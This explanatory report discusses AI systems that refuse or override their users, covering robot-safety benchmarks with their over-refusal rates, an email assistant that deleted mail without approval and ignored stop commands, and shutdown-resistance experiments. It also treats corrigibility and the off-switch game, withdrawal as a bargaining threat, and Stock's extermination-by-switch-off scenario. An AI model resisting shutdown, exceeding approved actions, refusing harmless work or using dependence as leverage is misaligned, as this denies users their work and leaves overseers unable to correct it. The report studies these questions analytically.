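*AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) defines rebel agents as AI agents that can oppose the goals or plans that others assign to them, or the behaviour of others. The idea is milder than the name suggests, since an earlier version in *The AI Rebellion* (Aha and Coman, 2017) includes mere reluctance and protest, and assumes that the agent normally cooperates with the person it sometimes opposes. Such an agent may reject an order or speak up unasked, for instance when a parent leaves the hob on.

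Aha and Coman list safety and ethics among an agent's motives for rebelling, but they also include "self-actualization". An agent might object to a task that doesn't suit its strengths or teaches it nothing. Such an objection wouldn't help a family that bought a robot to clean the bathroom. Coman and Aha also discuss agents that can justify a rebellion either sincerely or deceptively. A deceptive justification would hide the agent's real reason from the user.

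Guide dogs are a narrower model for machines that refuse commands. *Seeing Eye Dogs*, by the American guide dog school The Seeing Eye, describes how the school teaches "intelligent disobedience", in which a dog ignores a command that would endanger its handler, such as crossing against traffic or stepping off an empty subway platform. *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) proposes building a robot that could do the same and breaks the process into five steps.

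In their example, a blind handler says "hop up", the usual command to move on, as a car approaches. The robot's standing objective is to keep the handler safe. It must also understand where the handler wants to go and infer that the handler plans to cross here. It then checks that plan against its standing objective, finds a conflict, and resolves it by waiting or by leading the handler to another crossing. In their view, a wheelchair that is only prevented from hitting walls isn't intelligently disobedient, because it doesn't need to understand what its user is trying to do.

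Mirsky and Stone (2021) point out in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* that a rebel agent may act from selfish motives, whereas intelligent disobedience has to serve the handler's own aims. Intelligent disobedience is the better standard for a household product, though it depends on how well the machine understands those aims.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) extends the idea of intelligent disobedience to a scale of autonomy. A guide dog that refuses to cross a road is at level 2, and one that pulls its handler away from an obstacle is at level 3. At level 4, a warehouse robot might break through its fence to remove explosives from a fire. At level 5, disobedience would mean rejecting the whole mission. Mirsky notes that levels 4 and 5 are uncommon in current systems.

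Even some of the lower-level examples are questionable, such as a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. A lawyer who dismissed it for a good reason would call that tampering. Mirsky does set limits, saying that the agent and the person should share objectives, the boundaries should be clear, and human designers should keep ultimate control. But the designers' control doesn't help a lawyer who has no contact with them.

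*The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, a 2026 paper, makes a formal case for letting machines disobey their users. It models a human leader and a machine follower that knows more about the hazards. The follower can get the pair to the goal if a safe path exists, and can still prevent harm if none does. However, the hazards in the model never move, so it describes a street poorly.

A guide dog's disobedience works partly because standing still on a pavement is usually harmless. The handler has trained with the dog for about two weeks, knows what a refusal means and can let go of the harness. Mirsky and Stone want a robot that can overrule its handler in some hazardous situations and use a reasonable amount of force to stop them. Such a robot would protect someone who insists on stepping in front of a car, but it would also hold someone back if it mistook a parked car for a moving one.

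### Robots run by language models

General-purpose AI models can now control robot arms without special training, so researchers can test whether they refuse the orders they should. Early results were poor. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that in SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test of household robots, the most cautious of eight systems rejected only 10% of openly hazardous tasks.

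In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models five harmful tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup. When a user asked for instructions in text, the models refused 73% of the time. When the same models controlled a simulated two-armed robot, they refused 18% to 25% of the time, depending on the control method. Six of the models also directed the gripper's position on a physical robot, and refused in 18% of 612 trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the physical robot.

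Some models failed to recognise the object. Others read the labels on the bleach and ammonia and tried to pour anyway. In 174 runs where a model went along with the burner task, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models cite these dangers in text. Stabbing a baby doll drew the most refusals on the real robot, and half of the refusals made before the robot moved cited the possibility that the doll was a real infant. That is a sensible worry, but stabbing a doll hurts nobody, and the models almost never refused the more dangerous burner task.

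In everyday life, the order is more often innocent and the danger lies in the room. Alt (2026), in *SayDo*, built eleven such tasks, for example moving a knife when the only free surface is a child's toy box. Each had a harmless twin, such as a wooden spoon instead of the knife. Six models did the hazardous thing in 14% of cases when asked in text what a robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. The averages hide large differences:

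| Models controlling the robot | Did the hazardous thing | Left the harmless task undone |
|---|---|---|
| Three open-weight models | 80–90% | 9–12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 25% | 9–12% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 10% or less | 20–28% |

Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and run. Their hazard rates come only from the simulated arm, while the harmless-task rates also include a version in which the model received a text description of the robot's surroundings. The last column overstates wrongful refusal because it counts questions to the operator as well as refusals, and because more than a third of the unfinished tasks followed a failed movement. Even so, no model did well on both measures. The GPT models rarely caused harm, but they declined or asked a question 84% of the time when the scene offered a safe way to finish the job.

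The two studies had different results for the leading commercial models. Sun and colleagues found that all seven refused less once they controlled a robot, whereas Alt found no measurable drop in safety for the three commercial models in that study. Both studies tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so different models can't fully explain the results. Alt's robot had a command for speaking to the operator and usually learned about hazards from records, labels or the layout of the scene. Sun's tasks more often required the model to predict what an object would do. Either difference might matter, but neither study tested this. Both studies are small, with five and eleven tasks.

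In Alt's test, the models had flagged the hazard before 73% of their unsafe actions, so ignorance of the danger can't explain most of the failures. One model reasoned that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, decided to mention this in its final report, and then poured the bleach. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, offers the partial explanation that the program running the robot repeatedly requests the next movement from the model without prompting it to decide whether to proceed. Grover added a separate check that prompts for this decision, but tested it on only one model and one robot, before any movement had begun.

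Models that refuse an instruction can also give way too easily. When the operator pushed back on a refusal, the models in Alt's study gave way in 22% of cases where they controlled the robot, against 10% in chat. About three-quarters of all reversals came after the first reassurance, typically a remark that it would be fine. Briggs and Scheutz's robot also gave way, but the person who promised to catch it had addressed the danger of falling. Alt suggests requiring anyone who overrides a refusal to acknowledge the specific hazard. The GPT models never gave way in 1,131 attempts, which is reassuring when a refusal is correct but frustrating for users when it is mistaken.

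The largest test of wrongful refusal used a simulated hospital robot. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models 270 harmful orders, then 270 harmless versions of the same orders. On average, the models violated medical ethics in response to 54.4% of the harmful orders and refused 11.9% of the harmless ones. The median violation rate was 23.7% for commercial models and 72.8% for open-weight models.

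One of the harmful orders was to immediately increase the oxygen supply from a life support machine. This is dangerous if a visitor orders it but may be right if a doctor does, and the robot can't tell from the wording who is speaking. It would have to check the speaker's role, the fourth of Briggs and Scheutz's conditions.

### A car that will not start for a drunk driver

The harm from wrongful refusals depends heavily on how rare the danger is. In an illustrative case, a device that keeps drunk drivers from starting their cars catches 99% of them and wrongly stops 0.1% of other drivers. If 1,000 of every million trips have a drunk driver, the device stops 990 drunk drivers and 999 sober ones.

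| | Impaired | Sober | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car refuses to start | 990 | 999 | 1,989 |
| Car starts | 10 | 998,001 | 998,011 |

About half of the 1,989 refusals are wrong. The device wrongly refuses only one sober driver in a thousand, but there are 999 sober drivers for every drunk one. Its refusals would be far more reliable in the cars of people with drink-driving convictions. If 2% of their trips began with an impaired driver, about 95% of the refusals would be right.

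Whether the device is worthwhile also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose one impaired trip in 10,000 kills someone, and drivers stopped by the device don't find another car. The device would then save roughly one life for every 10,000 sober drivers it stops. Many people would accept 10,000 delays to save one life. But a few of those drivers may be taking someone to hospital or fleeing a violent partner, and for them a refusal could be as dangerous as the crash it is meant to prevent.

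A second test can help. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it would again stop only about one of the 999 sober drivers, but it would also let through about ten more impaired drivers. If a medical condition or a damaged sensor causes the error, however, the same driver will fail every time and will need a human to appeal to or another way to start the car.

In the infrastructure law of November 2021, the US Congress gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) three years to write a rule requiring new passenger vehicles to have systems that detect impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. The systems must detect impairment passively, by monitoring how the person drives or measuring blood alcohol. NHTSA published an early request for comments in January 2024, missed the November deadline and had still not issued a final rule in early 2026, so new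 cars do not yet have to include the technology. Manufacturers will have two to three years to comply once the rule is issued. Critics call the technology a "kill switch", and in January 2026 the House of Representatives voted down an attempt to block its funding.

The same arithmetic applies to household robots, where harmful orders are presumably rare. If one order in 1,000 is harmful and a robot performs like Nakao and Takemoto's average model, it will refuse about 119 harmless orders in every 1,000, and the one harmful order slightly less than half the time. About one refusal in 260 would be justified. This estimate is too pessimistic for ordinary orders such as fetching a towel, because Nakao and Takemoto wrote their harmless orders to resemble harmful ones. But a family that sees mostly wrong refusals will learn to ignore or disable them.

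A robot can reduce both errors by asking. *CATWAY* (2026) proposes a robot that chooses between executing, asking and refusing according to the cost of each mistake. A simple version goes like this. Let p be the probability that an order is harmful, H the cost of carrying out a harmful order, C the cost of refusing a harmless one, and a the cost of asking a question that settles the matter. Then:

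- Executing has an expected cost of p × H.
- Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C.
- Asking costs a.

Suppose a robot estimates the probability p that a command is harmful. Let H be the harm from carrying out a harmful command, C the loss from refusing a harmless one, and a the burden of asking the user first. If H = 100, C = 1 and a = 0.2, the robot should execute the command when p is below 0.2%, refuse when p is above 80%, and ask in between. If it couldn't ask, it would have to refuse whenever p was above about 1%. This only works if someone answers honestly and in time, and if the robot's estimate of p is sound. A drunk driver may claim to be sober, and a robot that asks about everything will annoy the family more with each question, which raises a.

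### MCAS, an override that pilots did not know about

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case of a machine overriding its users. It involved conventional automation rather than AI. A fixed program called MCAS worked as designed, but on false data. The crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019 together killed 346 people.

The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tends to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added MCAS to counteract this. When the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

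Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that the sensor MCAS relied on had been reading about 21 degrees too high. The captain could reverse each nose-down movement with a switch on the control wheel, but about five seconds after he released it, the same false reading triggered MCAS to push the nose down again. This happened more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

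The pilots had three ways to resist:

- Pulling back on the control column. On earlier 737s, this stopped automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled that protection for MCAS, which could not have done its job otherwise.
- Using the switch on the wheel. This worked each time, but only until MCAS started again.
- Cutting the electric power to the stabiliser with two switches between the seats, then turning a wheel by hand. This stopped MCAS for good.

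The crew that flew the same aircraft the evening before had used the third method, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. Their fault report didn't mention the method, so the next crew had to diagnose the fault themselves while several other warnings went off. They had no way of knowing that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, but a US House committee reported in 2020 that one of the company's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012.

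After the first crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator reminded pilots of the cut-out switches. The Ethiopian crew used them, according to that country's investigators. But by then the stabiliser was pushing the nose down and the aircraft was flying very fast, so the force of the air made the hand wheel too hard to turn. The crew apparently switched the power back on to use the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was a cause, but argued that the Ethiopian report gave too little weight to the crew's handling, including their failure to reduce engine power.

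A better-prepared crew might have survived, but Boeing had also built a system that needed an unusually good response from pilots, and hadn't told them about it. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from both sensors, acts only once per event and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column.

### An assistant that went on deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on the social network X how she lost control of OpenClaw, an AI assistant that runs on the user's own computer. She had connected it to her email and told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting them anyway. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer and shut it down by hand.

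Yue said her inbox was too large for the model's working memory, so the program condensed the earlier conversation to make room and lost her instruction. The assistant had worked well for weeks on a smaller test inbox, so she had good reason to trust it. This is her account alone, but the fault is plausible because language models can only follow instructions that are still in their working memory.

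Lost memory explains why the assistant started without approval, but not why it ignored the later messages. It may not have processed them until it finished a batch of work, or it may have given them too little weight. Either way, her stop command was just more text for the program to process. Nothing in the episode suggests that the assistant wanted to keep running.

Yue's fallback worked because the computer was in the same building and she could end the program without its cooperation. A household robot with the same fault could do a lot of damage before its owner got home. A phone app that sends its messages through the same model wouldn't help, just as Yue's didn't.

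### When a refusal serves the user

People accept a refusal more readily when they would have chosen the rule themselves. A blind person who trains with a guide dog wants it to stop at the kerb. A legislature can justify imposing an alcohol test on drivers who may never have agreed to it, because drunk drivers also kill other people, and voters can see the rule and have it changed. A rule that a manufacturer sets privately deserves more suspicion, since the company may be protecting itself from lawsuits or extra costs. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous, because it wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training.

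Users also need to know what a product will refuse to do before they rely on it. A parent who knows that the robot won't carry hot pots when a toddler is nearby can plan dinner accordingly, rather than finding out when a pot is boiling over and there is no time to arrange something else.

How a user should be able to override a device's refusal depends on who bears the risk. If only the user is at risk, as when a robot won't let its owner climb a ladder, an adult who understands the hazard should usually be able to overrule it. If other people are at risk, a simple bypass would defeat the purpose, since a drunk driver could use it to start a car that had refused. A driver whose car judges them drunk needs a way to contest the refusal that doesn't rely on their own word, such as a second test of a different kind. The car could also allow one slow emergency trip and record it, though some drunk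 drivers would use that as well. Appeals to remote staff are more flexible but can fail when many people need help at once, as Waymo's hotline did in San Francisco.

A manual control also has to work in the situation the machine has created. The crew of the 737 knew about the hand wheel in the cockpit but could not turn it at the speed the plane was flying. A designer who tests the release handle on a stationary robot arm should therefore also test it under the force the arm would exert if it were pressing someone against a wall.

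## Whether AI systems could withdraw by their own choice

In a chosen withdrawal, an AI system would stop helping, or threaten to, because this served an aim that nobody meant it to have. A robot that refuses to mix bleach with ammonia is not an example, because it is keeping to limits that its developers wanted. A system has an aim if it keeps steering towards the same result when circumstances change, and this doesn't require feelings or consciousness.

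Five things would have to be true for AI systems to do serious harm by choosing to withdraw. A system must have aims that last from one task to the next, understand that people value its cooperation, and be able to withhold it. Many copies or models must act together, and their users must be unable to replace them.

### Evidence on the five conditions

Lasting aims are the most disputed condition. In an experiment with thirteen leading models, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) found that three usually resisted a shutdown that would have interrupted their work. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that this reveals much about the models' aims. They had been told to finish a task, and nothing suggested that the shutdown served any purpose. Explicitly asking the models to allow the shutdown nearly eliminated the resistance in two of the three, but not in the third.

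Researchers at Google DeepMind then gave three models clearer instructions on how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. A system that valued its own survival should have resisted more on learning this, so the resistance more likely came from confusion over conflicting instructions.

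An aim also has to be stored somewhere to last. Summer Yue's email assistant apparently lost her instruction when its working memory filled up, and an aim that arose during a task could be lost in the same way. Training is a more plausible source of lasting aims, because a tendency trained into the model is present in every new session.

A capable language model could probably meet the second condition, understanding that people value its help. A care robot that has read its patient's medical notes has all the facts it needs to understand this. Using somebody's need for it as leverage is a further step, and neither shutdown experiment tested whether a model would take it.

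Systems run by general-purpose models can withhold their work. In the robot tests described earlier, some models declined or asked a question in most scenes that had a safe solution. They were being too cautious, but a system with other motives could decline in the same way. It could also work slowly or badly, and its owner would probably suspect a fault. A fixed program, such as the one that detects crashes in an airbag vest, cannot choose to withhold its work.

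If a single household robot stops, its owner needs to get it repaired. A general withdrawal would require many systems to stop at once. Copies of one model might do this without exchanging messages, since the same program in the same situation tends to do the same thing. It is harder to argue that different companies' models would act together. The comparison of 350 models found that they often make the same mistakes, but Thorstad reads most of the results from Schlatter's thirteen models as evidence against widespread resistance. If most models kept working, users could switch to those.

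Most people can still replace the AI in their products. When Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, for example, its rivals' cars kept driving. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing tasks to AI does not in itself mean a society permanently loses control, because people may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

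This last condition doesn't depend on any AI system's goals. It is met as people lose skills and alternatives disappear, so it could be met long before the other four. Those require more advanced systems than a thermostat or a vest. There is no good evidence that any product on sale meets all five.

### Why withholding might serve an aim

The usual argument is that a system can achieve very little once it is off. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Staying in operation therefore helps with almost any goal, even if the system doesn't value its own existence. Extra money, computing power or freedom of action also makes most goals easier to reach. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different goals would have reason to pursue the same means.

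On its own, this argument favours cooperation, because a robot that stops helping gives its owner a reason to switch it off. Withholding help makes sense mainly as a bargaining move, in which the system stops working until people give it something, such as more computing power.

Suppose cooperating is worth 50 to the system, getting its demand is worth 80, and being replaced is worth 0. If its users will either give in or replace it, the system does better on average by withholding cooperation only when the chance of replacement is below 37.5%. A household with a spare robot could easily replace the first, so it would have little to fear from such a threat.

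Thorstad's main objection to the convergence argument is that a system may have several goals. Staying on may help a robot tidy the house but conflict with its goal of respecting the family's wishes. Whether it resists being switched off then depends on its goals and how much weight each has, which the convergence argument doesn't establish.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) gave a mathematical version of the argument. They assumed that a trained system is equally likely to have learned any goals that fit its behaviour in training. The system then enters an unfamiliar situation in which one choice shuts it down and the others let it continue. For any set of goals that favours shutdown, swapping the value of being shut down with the value of some state the system can keep returning to produces new goals that fit the training equally well. If the system gives enough weight to the distant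 future, these new goals favour continuing. The more such states there are, the less likely the system is to choose shutdown.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one before. He cites research showing that AI models also apply what they have learned to new cases. This is a good reply to the theorem, but models don't always apply what they learned in one setting to another. Sun and colleagues found that models that refused harmful requests in text complied with them while controlling a robot.

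Thorstad argues against the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. The claim that some household robots may one day withdraw is much weaker, so it needs less evidence. He also thinks few people would dispute that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations, unless developers do a good deal to prevent it.

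Even so, resisting shutdown is different from withdrawing, which means stopping work that should continue. The models in Schlatter's experiment kept working when they should have stopped. The best-known evidence that AI systems might defy people therefore gives little direct support to the idea that they would go on strike.

### Corrigibility

Developers could try to build systems that accept correction whatever their other aims are. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, although it would by default have an incentive to resist. They require at least four things of it:

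- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports them.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it, including when it changes itself or creates new systems.

These requirements are hard to turn into goals for a machine. Suppose a system earns points for its normal work and separate points for shutting down when someone presses its off button. The system gains by keeping people away from the button if shutting down earns too little, and by getting someone to press it if shutting down earns too much. In the second case, a robot could behave badly so that its owner will turn it off, which would be a kind of withdrawal.

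An obvious solution is to make the system indifferent to shutdown by adjusting its points so that it expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button, but Soares and colleagues found that this can give the system a reason to press the button itself. In their example, the system gets 10 points if a coin lands on heads and nothing for tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands on tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, and the expected score without a press is 10. The adjustment gives a shutdown the same score, so the system now expects 10 points whichever way the coin lands.

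The coin still lands on tails half the time, but the system gains by shutting itself down whenever tails comes up. A household robot with this flaw might turn itself off when things went badly.

An indifferent system also won't make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that machines it builds or programs obey a shutdown command. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements.

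Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple simulated agents to have no preference between long and short runs. The agents collected coins almost as efficiently as possible, whatever the run's length. Thorstad objects that such agents pass up extra time in which they could do more good. An agent like this has little reason to bargain for its survival, which is reassuring, but people who depend on a care robot also want it to make some effort to keep its battery charged.

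Obeying a shutdown command at once can also be dangerous. Soares and colleagues give the example of a system operating heavy machinery on a building site, where an immediate stop could endanger people nearby. The robotaxis that stopped in the middle lanes of Wuhan's ring roads posed a similar danger, although nobody had pressed a shutdown button.

Corrigibility protects users only if the people who can correct the system act in the users' interest. A corrigible robot would obey its supplier's order to stop, so corrigibility would not help a family whose supplier wanted to end the service.

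### The off-switch game

Soares and colleagues looked for goals that would make a system accept shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an act worth U to her, while being switched off is worth 0. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and let her decide whether to press the off switch.

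A rational human lets the robot act if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative. Asking is therefore worth max(U, 0), the larger of the two, which can never be less than U or less than 0. The same must be true on average, so:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible. The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without asking, so asking is never worse.

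For example, the robot may think that rearranging the medicine cabinet has a 75% chance of being worth 40 to its owner and a 25% chance of being worth −60. Acting at once is worth 15 on average. If the robot asks first, she allows the good version and stops the bad one, which raises the average to 30. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone than by acting at once or by withdrawing, since switching itself off is worth 0.

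The result depends on the owner judging well. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, asking is worth 30 − 45e, so it beats acting at once only if e is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Showing the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the child would be a poor judge of its driving. But a robot that wrongly rated its adult owner's judgment as no better than a toddler's would have the same reason to bypass her.

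The robot must also be uncertain to the right degree. If it is sure what its owner wants, it gains nothing by asking, and even a small chance that she will make a mistake is a reason not to ask. If it is far too unsure, it will be safe but not very useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, because the original's assumptions about both are typically unrealistic.

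Soares and colleagues had already warned that uncertainty about goals may not be enough. They imagined a system designed to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are unhappy. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and try to find out, yet still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it would be uncertain about how to maximise satisfaction but not about whether it should. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot's real objective is whatever the human values, which is difficult to build into a machine.

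### When switching off hurts the user

In the published game, the human loses nothing by being without the robot. In an extension new to this report, switching the robot off harms her by C, because she can no longer manage well without it. She therefore presses the button only when U is below −C. If C = 50, she lets the robot go ahead with an act that harms her by 40, because stopping it would harm her by 50.

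The inequality still holds in the form E[max(U, −C)] ≥ max(E[U], −C), so the robot still never does worse by asking. But asking achieves less as C rises, as the medicine cabinet shows:

| Cost of switching off, C | Robot acts at once | Robot asks first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| 20 | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| 50 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 67 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The values 20 and 67 come from the invented user in the first section, whose dependence was 20 on the day of adoption and 67 after five years. They apply here if switching off means a year without the system. After five years, she would allow even the version that leaves her 60 worse off, so in this example she would never use the off switch, although it still works.

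The robot also learns less from her decisions. In the original game, if she leaves the button alone, the act must be good for her, or at least harmless. In the extended game, it only has to be less bad than losing the robot. A robot that ignored C would conclude that she approved of an act that harmed her by 40, and might then do it more often.

C is also roughly what she would lose if the system withdrew, so it limits how much the system could extract from her by threatening to withdraw. The robot in the game aims for what is best for her and has no reason to raise C. A system with other aims, or a supplier, could gain by making her more dependent on the system.

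The extension covers only one decision, so it is too pessimistic about recurring harm. If the robot harmed her by 40 every month and pressing the button ended this for a single loss of 50, she should press it before the second month. She can also reduce that loss, C, in advance. If a neighbour's help or a simpler device brought it down to 10, she would again stop the act that harms her by 40.

### Giving AI systems the right to make contracts

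If developers can't reliably prevent a system from having aims of its own, they could try to make cooperation serve those aims. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Their proposal concerns systems that have goals that conflict with people's, can plan strategically, and have at least moderate power, which excludes simple devices such as thermostats.

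Such a system would be a company's property under present law, and the company could switch it off or reprogram it at will. Salib and Goldstein model the resulting conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

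Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 points each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. An agreement not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains. An AI system might develop a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. In the model, each trade earns both sides 3 points, so after 1,667 trades each has 5,001, more than it could get by attacking.

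An AI system with the right to earn income and make contracts would have money to lose by breaking them, so a court could deter it with damages. But a party that can accept a contract can usually decline one too, so the same rights could make some withdrawals legal. A family that relied on such a system would need a contract with a long notice period.

The figure of 1,667 holds only if both sides value a distant trade as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades were needed, but if the discount is large enough, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.0006 = 5,000 points, the same as an attack. That is a discount of about 20% a year with one trade a day, which is high, but only about 3% a year with one trade a week, which is ordinary.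 The proposal's success therefore depends on trade being frequent and valuable relative to what an attack would gain, though the calculation doesn't refute the proposal because the points are invented.

Even if trade is worth more, attacking is still the best response for a side that expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein accept this and argue that granting the rights would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

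They also concede that the incentives would fail if human work became worthless to AI systems. They think human work could keep its value for a long time, even if AI becomes better at everything. Suppose an AI system can repair a server in one hour and a person needs ten. If the system can earn $1,000 an hour from research, it gains by paying the person anything less than $1,000 for the repair. This no longer holds if the system can cheaply run another copy of itself to do the repair.

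Copies pose another problem for the proposal. Salib and Goldstein warn that private law rights might no longer make people safer if an AI system could easily coordinate with many copies of itself, and they would deny AI systems any right to reproduce. But suppliers would still make copies by selling more household robots.

AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast interview with Salib, discusses whether companies could profit from AI systems that have rights, and what counts as one AI. A company may have little reason to build a system that keeps its own earnings. If a thousand robots run the same model, a court would have to decide whether all of them are responsible when one breaches a contract.

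Thorstad's objections also bear on the assumption underlying Salib and Goldstein's proposal, that a misaligned system would have strong incentives to resist being switched off. If developers can train systems to give enough weight to human wishes, those incentives may be weak, and the rights would solve a problem that developers could have avoided.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes stronger rights, under which an AI system would own its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing resources it needs to exist, and nobody could take them away. The paper considers the objection that a system might accept such a contract while weak and abandon it once strong. It replies that AI systems would also want the contract's protection against one another.

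That may give them a reason to stay loyal, but inalienable ownership conflicts with corrigibility, which means that people can alter a system or turn it off. If the model in a care robot legally owned itself, the supplier might not be allowed to correct a dangerous fault without the model's consent.

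## Whether a general withdrawal would be catastrophic

In a general withdrawal, the AI in cars, homes, factories and power networks would stop at the same time. The fullest recent description is *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract published on Live Science from the biophysicist Gregory Stock's 2026 book *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*.

In his scenario, a superintelligent AI that wants to be rid of people waits a hundred years. In that time people give it control of their vehicles, build it into their homes and make all commerce digital. They also train robots to run the factories and do everything else that people now do. Then, without warning, the AI switches itself off worldwide. Power, water, heat, transport and communication stop, and nobody knows why. Within months, 95% of people are dead. The survivors have no seeds, no simple tools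 and no knowledge of farming. Later the AI turns everything back on and hunts down whoever is left.

According to Live Science's introduction, Stock does not believe in such doomsday scenarios. He argues in the extract that an AI would have little reason to get rid of people, who already work hard to build its data centres, chips and power stations, and that it would prefer space to a wet planet. He uses the switch-off to show that a superintelligence could exterminate people without fighting them.

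For this to happen as he describes, AI must control almost everything, and all of it must stop at once. People must have no working fallback and be unable to make repairs in time. The machines must also be able to start again without people.

### How much would have to stop

A withdrawal would do much less harm where dependence on AI is only partial. If AI decides when a town's water pumps run but a worker can also start them by hand, the town has water again soon after someone gets there. The outage becomes deadly if the builders left out manual controls or nobody knows how to use them. Both are possible, since Zoox already builds cars without steering wheels and people lose skills they don't practise. But Stock's conclusion holds only if one of these problems exists at nearly every waterworks, power station and farm on Earth.

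A withdrawal of AI could kill 95% of people through their own dependence only if at least 95% of people depended on it. People in poor farming regions would be the least likely to die this way, because a family that grows its own food with hand tools loses little when the machines stop. Such families may be rare in a hundred years. Some people who didn't depend on AI might still die if hungry neighbours took their food.

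Stock sometimes writes of a single superintelligence and sometimes of several. The difference is important because a single system can stop on its own, while several would have to agree to stop. Each would have a reason to break the agreement, because the one that kept running could take over the others' customers, electricity and chips. It could also keep hospitals and power stations going.

The AI industry today is somewhere between these two cases. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) describes an industry dominated by a few frontier models, the most capable ones. Copies of one model could stop together by treating a certain date as the signal. But suppliers now replace their leading models within about a year, so a plan to stop in a century would have to survive about a hundred replacements without any developer noticing it.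 This would be easier if AI systems trained their own successors.

After a shared fault or an attack, by contrast, the supplier would try to restore the service, and nobody would have spent a century making sure people had no fallback.

### Restarting the Iberian grid

People can survive even a total stop if they can restore essential services before supplies run out. The blackout of 28 April 2025 tested this across Spain and Portugal, although AI did not cause it.

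ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation from the association of Europe's grid operators, reports that shortly after 12:32 p.m., power plants in south-western Spain disconnected in three groups within 20 seconds. Each loss raised the voltage, which made more plants disconnect. Automatic defences cut off some customers, but this couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage. A few seconds later, the lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

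Most power stations need electricity to start, for example to run their pumps and controls. After a total blackout, operators need either power from a neighbouring grid or a few stations that can start by themselves, called black-start units. The Spanish and Portuguese operators used hydroelectric plants and also received help from France and Morocco, according to a report from the German university FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU, 2025). Each black-start unit first supplied a small section of the grid around it, and the operators then joined the sections.

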